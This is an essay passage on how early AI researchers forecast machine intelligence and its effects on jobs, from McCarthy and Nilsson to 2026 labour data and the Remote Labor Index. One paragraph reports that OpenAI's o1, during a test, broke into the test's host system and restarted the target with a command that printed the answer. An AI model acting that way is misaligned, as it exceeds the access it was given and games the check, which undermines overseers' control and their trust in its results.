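Yudkowsky thought the disaster could happen in two ways. First, an AI with decent goals might fail to foresee what its plan would do to people. He considered this unlikely in a machine clever enough to dismantle the solar system, and expected to see plenty of small mistakes of this kind in laboratories first. Second, the designers might make the proof the machine's ultimate goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for the sake of other things, such as telling somebody the answer, and a machine with only the bare goal would lack that context.

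In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. This refutes the story's assumption that the problem is so hard that a machine would need a planet's worth of computers to solve it. It also shows that people can get a proof from an AI without giving it an all-consuming goal, but not how a system that had such a goal and the means to pursue it would behave. The example is about such a system, and any other difficult task would serve as well.

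Mistakes of the sort that Yudkowsky expected have appeared on a very small scale. In September 2024 OpenAI described a test in which its o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start because of a fault. The model got into the system running the test and used it to restart the computer with a command that printed the answer. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI remarked that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

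### McCarthy's 1.7 Einsteins

McCarthy thought that nobody could know when machines would equal people. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He guessed that it would take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found that he gave the same range for domestic robots in 1978, and in 1981 Minsky quoted him as having said four to 400 years.

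McCarthy was joking about the fractions but serious about the order. Once physicists understood nuclear fission, the Manhattan Project could plan the building of a bomb, hire people and set deadlines, but nobody could have set a deadline for the physics itself. McCarthy believed that AI still needed basic discoveries of that kind, and a range whose top is a hundred times its bottom is a fair way to express that. The range runs from 1982 to 2477, which makes it almost impossible to refute, but McCarthy was really using it to refuse to make a forecast.

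McCarthy may have learned this from hard experience. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec was writing 25 years later, though, so his account may be inaccurate.

In 2005 McCarthy published "The Future of AI: A Manifesto" in *AI Magazine*. He named human-level AI as the field's long-term goal, still without giving a date, and wanted basic researchers to judge their work by how far it advanced that goal. He admitted that nobody could yet define human-level AI directly, but said researchers could point to things that people could do and the best programs could not, such as playing Go at master level and learning science from the internet. Programs reached master level at Go about a decade later, and current language models have learned a great deal of science from text on the internet.

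It is arguable whether the scientific breakthroughs, McCarthy's "Einsteins", came before the large engineering effort, as he said they should. The systems of 2026 depend on a few important ideas about neural networks, several of them from the 1980s, and on an enormous amount of engineering and money. McCarthy might have had to revise his estimate of how much of each was needed.

### Feigenbaum and the Fifth Generation

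In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year national plan to build what it called fifth-generation computers, which would reason from large stores of knowledge and understand speech and writing. Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck responded with *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They forecast that machines would replace people as the producers of new knowledge. They described robots that kept old people company and never tired of their stories, and an "intelligent newspaper" that learned what its reader liked by watching the reader browse. They also warned that the United States would lose its leading position unless it started its own project on the scale of the moon landings.

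Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the book that October in The New York Review of Books. He expected Japan to produce some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he thought the chances of full success were very dim. He reminded readers of what Simon and Newell had promised in 1958. But he worried more about the world the book recommended. He argued that a robot that listened to lonely people would be lying when it claimed to enjoy their stories, and that a newspaper that knew what made its readers angry could pass their names to the police. He also thought most of the money and most of the uses would be military.

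Weizenbaum was right about Japan. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than 50 billion yen. Its researchers built working parallel computers, which carried out many logical steps at once, but ordinary workstations were improving so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones. When the project ended, the government gave the software away.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted what machines would eventually do more accurately than who would build them or how. News feeds that learn from browsing are now widespread, though Weizenbaum saw what was wrong with that kind of newspaper before anyone had built one. Many people confide in chatbots, but robots do not yet routinely bathe and feed the elderly.

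He was less convincing when he denied that computers could produce knowledge. He wrote that when a computer adds 2 and 5 to get 7, nobody can recover the original numbers from the 7, so the machine has lost information and created none. In that strict sense a mathematical proof contains nothing new either, because the axioms already imply its conclusion, but mathematicians don't know the conclusion until someone finds the proof.

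### Nilsson's twenty to fifty years

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson reported that many AI scientists expected machines to surpass human mental abilities within twenty to fifty years, or between 2004 and 2034. He used this forecast as a premise in an argument about work.

It is hard to tell how many people Nilsson meant by "many". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. More than half therefore gave dates within Nilsson's outer limit, counted from 1972. But few experts put such a date in print after the disappointments of the early 1970s. A collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and all three extrapolated the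 growth of computing power. Nilsson may have been reporting what colleagues said in informal conversation.

The early end of the range was far too early. In March 2004 the American military offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entrant travelled just over seven miles.

The late end of the forecast range looks plausible. By December 2026 AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still fail at many ordinary assignments that a competent freelancer would complete, and they learn little from one job to the next. Machines have passed people on a long list of individual mental abilities but are not yet better at everything, and the forecast still has eight years to run.

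Nilsson became more cautious than the colleagues he had quoted. In an interview with Alexander Kruel in 2011 or 2012, he estimated a 10% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs as well as people by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

### Whether, when, and whether it would be good

These writers were answering three separate questions, and a poor answer to one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. In 1983, Weizenbaum treated Simon and Newell's missed deadline, by then 15 years past, as a sign that their ambition was absurd, but it showed only that they were bad at predicting dates.

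The presidents discussed here agreed on whether machines could match people. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) noticed that doubters tended to deny machines whichever ability looked hardest at the time. They denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. By the 1960s, some people granted that machines could solve problems but said they could never really learn. These failed denials are a good reason to ask for an argument when someone makes a new one, though they don't prove that it will fail too.

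The presidents disagreed by centuries on timing. McCarthy's refusal to name a date has held up better than any forecast Newell or Minsky made before 1970, but it was not much use to anyone who had to plan. A government deciding in 1984 whether to prepare for machines that could do most mental work would have learned more from Nilsson's range, even though half of it was wrong.

The presidents disagreed most about whether machines that equal or surpass people would be good. Minsky wanted such machines to be humanity's heirs. McCarthy told him in 1976 that the sensible design was a machine that obeyed people and fully informed them of the consequences of each course of action. McCarthy also thought that nobody should let a program they didn't understand act on its own where it could cause a disaster. Newell promised an enchanted land in public, but a friend recalled decades later that he was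 blunter in private. By the friend's account, Newell thought the popular 1970s idea that machines and humans would each do what they did best was nonsense, because machines would keep getting smarter and leave little for humans to do.

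## Nilsson's argument that AI would end most paid work

Nilsson published his bleakest thoughts about jobs in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* in the summer of 1984, the year after his presidency ended, whereas Newell seems to have shared his only with friends.

He had tried out the ideas twice in August 1983, the month of his presidential address. He first raised the subject on a panel at the IJCAI conference in Karlsruhe, West Germany. A few days later he raised it again at a workshop near Vienna, at an institute where researchers from both sides of the Cold War worked together. Trappl and Vasko (1983) collected the workshop contributions in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*.

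In his paper for the workshop, Nilsson wrote that within about 50 years machines would be able to do all or nearly all of the world's physical and mental work. He argued that economic growth would not preserve employment, because machines would do the new jobs too. Most people would be poor despite the economy's enormous wealth unless governments found a way to separate income from work. He believed people could live full lives without jobs, but he expected the transition to be the hardest part.

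The other contributors were less sure. Margaret Boden, who studied minds and computers at the University of Sussex, expected AI to "decimate" traditional factory and clerical jobs and did not know whether enough new ones would appear. She made an exception for work in which human contact is essential. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University thought intelligent machines would create many more jobs than they destroyed, as he believed microelectronics had done in Japan. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale correctly predicted that AI would cause little unemployment for ten years, since AI programs were expensive and hardly anyone knew how to write them.

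### From cheap machines to vanishing wages

Nilsson's 1984 article is based on the premise that AI will eventually be able to do whatever people can do. He expected producers to replace people with machines because AI would be cheaper than human labour. He also thought that demand for goods and services was finite, so rising output could not make up for the lost work indefinitely. The labour share, the part of total income that people earn by working, would therefore fall towards zero.

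Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 pays for labour and $40 covers everything else. AI then does nearly all the work, and the labour cost drops to $3. If competition forces the producer to pass on the saving, the price falls to $43 and labour's share falls from 60% to about 7%.

But buyers now have $57 left over. If they spend it all on services that people perform without machines, such as private music lessons, labour earns $57 there and $3 from the original product, for a total of $60 again. If they spend it on more products like the first one, labour gets only 7% of it, or about $4, and its total income is $7. Nilsson thought the second case was closer to the truth because too few services would resist automation.

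Some economists rejected the idea of finite demand. In *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, Mabry and Sharplin argued that human wants are unlimited, so people will always be able to find as much work as they choose to do. Past experience supported them. In 1965 the businessman John Snyder had said that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 American jobs a week. At that rate it would have eliminated nearly 40 million over the next 19 years, but total employment grew considerably in that time. But unlimited wants create jobs only if employers need people to satisfy them. Even endless demand for new films won't create work for actors if machines can make the films for less.

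### Simon's answer

Herbert Simon, Newell's old collaborator and the winner of the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, was as optimistic about machines as anyone in AI, but he did not think that capable machines would make people unemployable. He based this view on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to do, even when someone else is better at everything.

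A machine might be able to write ten reports or tidy two rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or tidy one room. The machine is better at both. But for each room tidied, the machine gives up five reports it could have written, while the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to tidy.

Simon also had an equation. If a unit of output sells for 1, that price has to cover its wages and its capital costs:

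wage × labour per unit + capital cost per unit = 1

If each unit takes 0.6 hours of labour and 0.4 in capital costs, the hourly wage is 1. If better technology halves the labour to 0.3 hours and capital costs stay the same, the wage doubles to 2. Workers as a group still receive 60% of the income, and they produce twice as much per hour.

Nilsson objected that the capital cost would not stay the same, because the machines that replace labour are capital. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.7 per unit of output, only 0.3 remains to pay for 0.3 hours of work. The hourly wage is still 1, but a unit of output needs half as many hours, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 30%.

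In this example, 0.7 is also the highest capital cost that a producer would accept. At a wage of 1, the new method costs 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the same as the old one, and a producer wouldn't switch to a method that costs more. This gives workers some protection, but it is limited because the price of capital can rise. If machines become so useful that their owners can charge more for them, or if their use raises the cost of land and energy, the capital cost could reach 0.85, which would lower the wage to 0.5.

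Comparative advantage has a similar limit. Suppose machines become plentiful and an hour of machine time costs $1. If a machine can tidy a room in half an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents to do it. The person still has a comparative advantage in tidying but can't live on it. Simon conceded that wages could in principle fall below subsistence. This is a large concession, because Nilsson needed to show only that most people could not earn a living from work, not that they would have nothing useful to do.

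The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that people would lose their place as the main factor of production, as horses did on farms when tractors arrived (quoted by Autor and Salomons in *Robocalypse Now*). A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but the work no longer paid for its feed. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, can vote themselves an income and own the machines.

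### Leontief's numbers

Nilsson took most of his figures from Leontief, another Nobel laureate. In his 1982 *Scientific American* article *The Distribution of Work and Income*, Leontief had argued that machines could harm an economy by taking away workers' purchasing power. Shorter working weeks had eased the problem in the past, but by 1982 the week had stopped shrinking. Nilsson's remark about poverty in the midst of wealth closely follows a joke in the article, in which humanity works its way back into Paradise and starves there because nobody earns a wage.

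One of the figures came from Leontief's work with Faye Duchin, who estimated that computers would save about 10% of American labour over twenty years. They used input-output analysis, which starts from a table showing the labour and the output from other industries that each industry needs. They changed the entries to reflect the spread of computers, then calculated how many workers the economy would need.

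The American economy employed about 99 million people in 1980 and 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was only 4%. This does not refute the estimate, because Leontief and Duchin compared the workers needed in 2000 with the number that the same output would have required without the new technology, and output grew far more than 10%. According to the publisher's description of Leontief and Duchin (1986), *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly.

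Leontief and Duchin's method also had problems. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technology and Employment* (1987) pointed out that they had ignored how lower costs raise demand. They had also assumed that only computer technology would advance, and so predicted that farms would need more workers by 2000. The Academy's panel found too little evidence for their gloomier projections.

The other forecast, which was easier to test, was that Austrian unemployment would rise from 2% to 10% by 1990 if working hours did not fall. According to the OECD's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, the rate was 1.9% in 1980 and 3.2% in 1990. A second series, on DBnomics, gives 3.6% for 1990, and neither series goes above 4.1% during the decade.

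From the mid-1980s, many Austrian industries cut the standard week from 40 hours to 38.5. If every employer had done so and hired people to cover all the missing hours, employment would have risen by about 4%. Even on these assumptions, which are far too generous, the shorter week would explain only a little over half of the gap between forecast and outcome, so the forecast was much too high.

### Income without jobs

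Nilsson thought most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, so they ought to welcome machines that could do those jobs for them. They feared such machines partly for economic reasons, since losing a job meant losing an income, and partly for psychological ones, since work gave people company, recognition and a sense of purpose.

Nilsson's first recommendation was that governments should stop pursuing full employment. At the workshop he had complained that make-work schemes were only a way of distributing income, and a poor one, because they forced people to do unnecessary and usually unpleasant work. He preferred to use government payments and to spread share ownership so that ordinary people would receive part of the income from machines.

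Share ownership deals with the problem most directly. If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, a labour share of 7% would not make anybody poor. But most people buy shares out of their wages, so they would have to buy them before their wages disappeared, or the government would have to give them shares.

Nilsson also suggested taxing automation to pay for public works, and shortening the working week, during the transition. The tax would slow the automation that was supposed to make everyone rich, though he may have thought the delay worthwhile. A shorter week could easily absorb a 10% saving in labour, by going from 40 hours to 36. It could not absorb the change in the $100 product, where labour costs fell to a twentieth, because sharing the remaining work among the same number of people would mean a two-hour week.

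Nilsson expected the whole change to take one or two generations, which means until somewhere between about 2010 and 2045.

### Letters to the editor

In early 1985, *AI Magazine* published five readers' letters under the heading *AI's Impact on Employment*, followed by Nilsson's replies. Four of the writers disagreed with him.

Robert Park of Ohio had shown friends Nilsson's claim that machines would surpass people within twenty to fifty years. A typical response was that AI scientists had been watching too much television. Park thought machines would probably never master a language just by listening and observing, as small children do, and he doubted that they would do original AI research. Nilsson replied that he wouldn't want to bet on either barrier holding. Machines have since overcome both, although language models needed far more language than any child hears.

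David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the working week had not got shorter in fifty years, despite great progress in automation, and that many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. He expected both employment and unemployment to continue, and displaced car workers to suffer as a result. He asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate. Nilsson answered that the usual choice was unfair, because workers could either automate and lose a dull job along with its income, or refuse and keep both. He wanted them to have a third option, which was to automate and use the extra output to pay themselves an income that did not depend on work. He admitted that technologists could supply only half of this, and that the rest was up to everyone.

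That addresses Drager's point about votes but not his point about history. Nilsson thought the next fifty years would differ from the last fifty because machines would become able to do everything, including any new jobs that appeared. This was a forecast about technology that nobody could check in 1985.

Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida asked whether the world's most pressing need was really "more goods with less toil". Nilsson agreed that it was not, and that pollution and the depletion of resources were just as serious as the problems he had written about. Dungan also suspected that the unhappy people in an automated economy would be those who still had to work, surrounded by neighbours who didn't. Nilsson did not reply to this point, but it matters for his remedies because an income that everyone receives makes it harder to persuade people to do the jobs that remain.

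Joop Schopman agreed that high technology would cause enormous unemployment, though he did not believe that AI would match people completely. He doubted that the owners of fully automated factories would pay to support everyone else. He thought they would move to countries with lower taxes, so any solution would require agreement between governments. Nilsson replied only that Schopman did not seem to suggest any solutions, which is unfair, since international agreement is one. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, partly to stop them from doing what Schopman described.

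### "This time really is different"

Three decades later Nilsson returned to the subject in *The Future of Work*, published in the American magazine Pacific Standard. He had not changed his mind about the economics. Experts had always said that automation created more jobs than it destroyed, but he believed "this time really is different". He expected new jobs to appear, but thought machines would be able to do many of them, so there would be no net gain in jobs and perhaps a loss. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education, and thought lawyers, radiologists, stockbrokers and journalists would feel the effects soon.

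Nilsson's remedies were much the same: a negative income tax (a payment to people whose income falls below some level), shorter work weeks, and shares for all citizens. Rebuilding roads and schools would provide work until machines took that over too.

In 1984 Nilsson had told people to greet the end of work enthusiastically, but now he wrote that nobody had come up with any good answers. He still imagined the unemployed taking up glass-blowing and golf, but he also worried about drugs, theft and gang warfare, and he wondered whether an outdated political system would block the needed changes.

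### Jobs, wages and machines by 2026

Long-run evidence supports about half of Nilsson's argument. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) studied four decades of data from industries in many rich countries. They found that automation reduced employment in the industries that automated, but that gains in other industries made up for the loss. Labour's share of income also fell in the automating industries, without offsetting gains elsewhere. These findings support Simon's view that people would still find work, and Nilsson's view that a smaller part of total income would go to them.

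The balance may also have been getting worse before modern AI arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slow growth in American employers' demand for labour to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks for people and slower productivity growth.

Early studies disagree about how generative AI affects jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys about chatbots to official Danish records and detected no effect on earnings or hours. Both results could be correct, because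 a firm may stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both studies measured the effects of models much weaker than those of late 2026.

More recent figures are patchy. A newsletter, coai's *show me the money*, reported that employers blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts they announced in May 2026. The American economy added 172,000 jobs that month. Employers' explanations are weak evidence, because telling investors that they are adopting AI sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people.

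The fall in the labour share is only weak evidence for Nilsson's argument. In American business outside farming, the share fell from above 60% in the early 1980s to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But most of the fall came in the 2000s, before AI could do much office work, and economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies.

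Nilsson's first premise, that AI can do whatever people can do, is now easier to test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects to complete from start to finish. The index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 464* that they include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's version, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

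| Date | Best agent | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 16% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

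A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Every project in the index is a self-contained task that a freelancer can deliver as a computer file, and most people's jobs are messier. When Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A client who can't tell good work from bad also has to pay someone to check it.

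The premise about services has held up less well so far. In 2025, health care and social assistance supplied most of the new jobs in the United States. Much of this work is the kind Boden made an exception for in 1983, looking after other people, and a good part of the $57 has been going to it. Nilsson's fifty years run until about 2033. For his argument to succeed, machines have to become good at this work too, and patients have to accept them.
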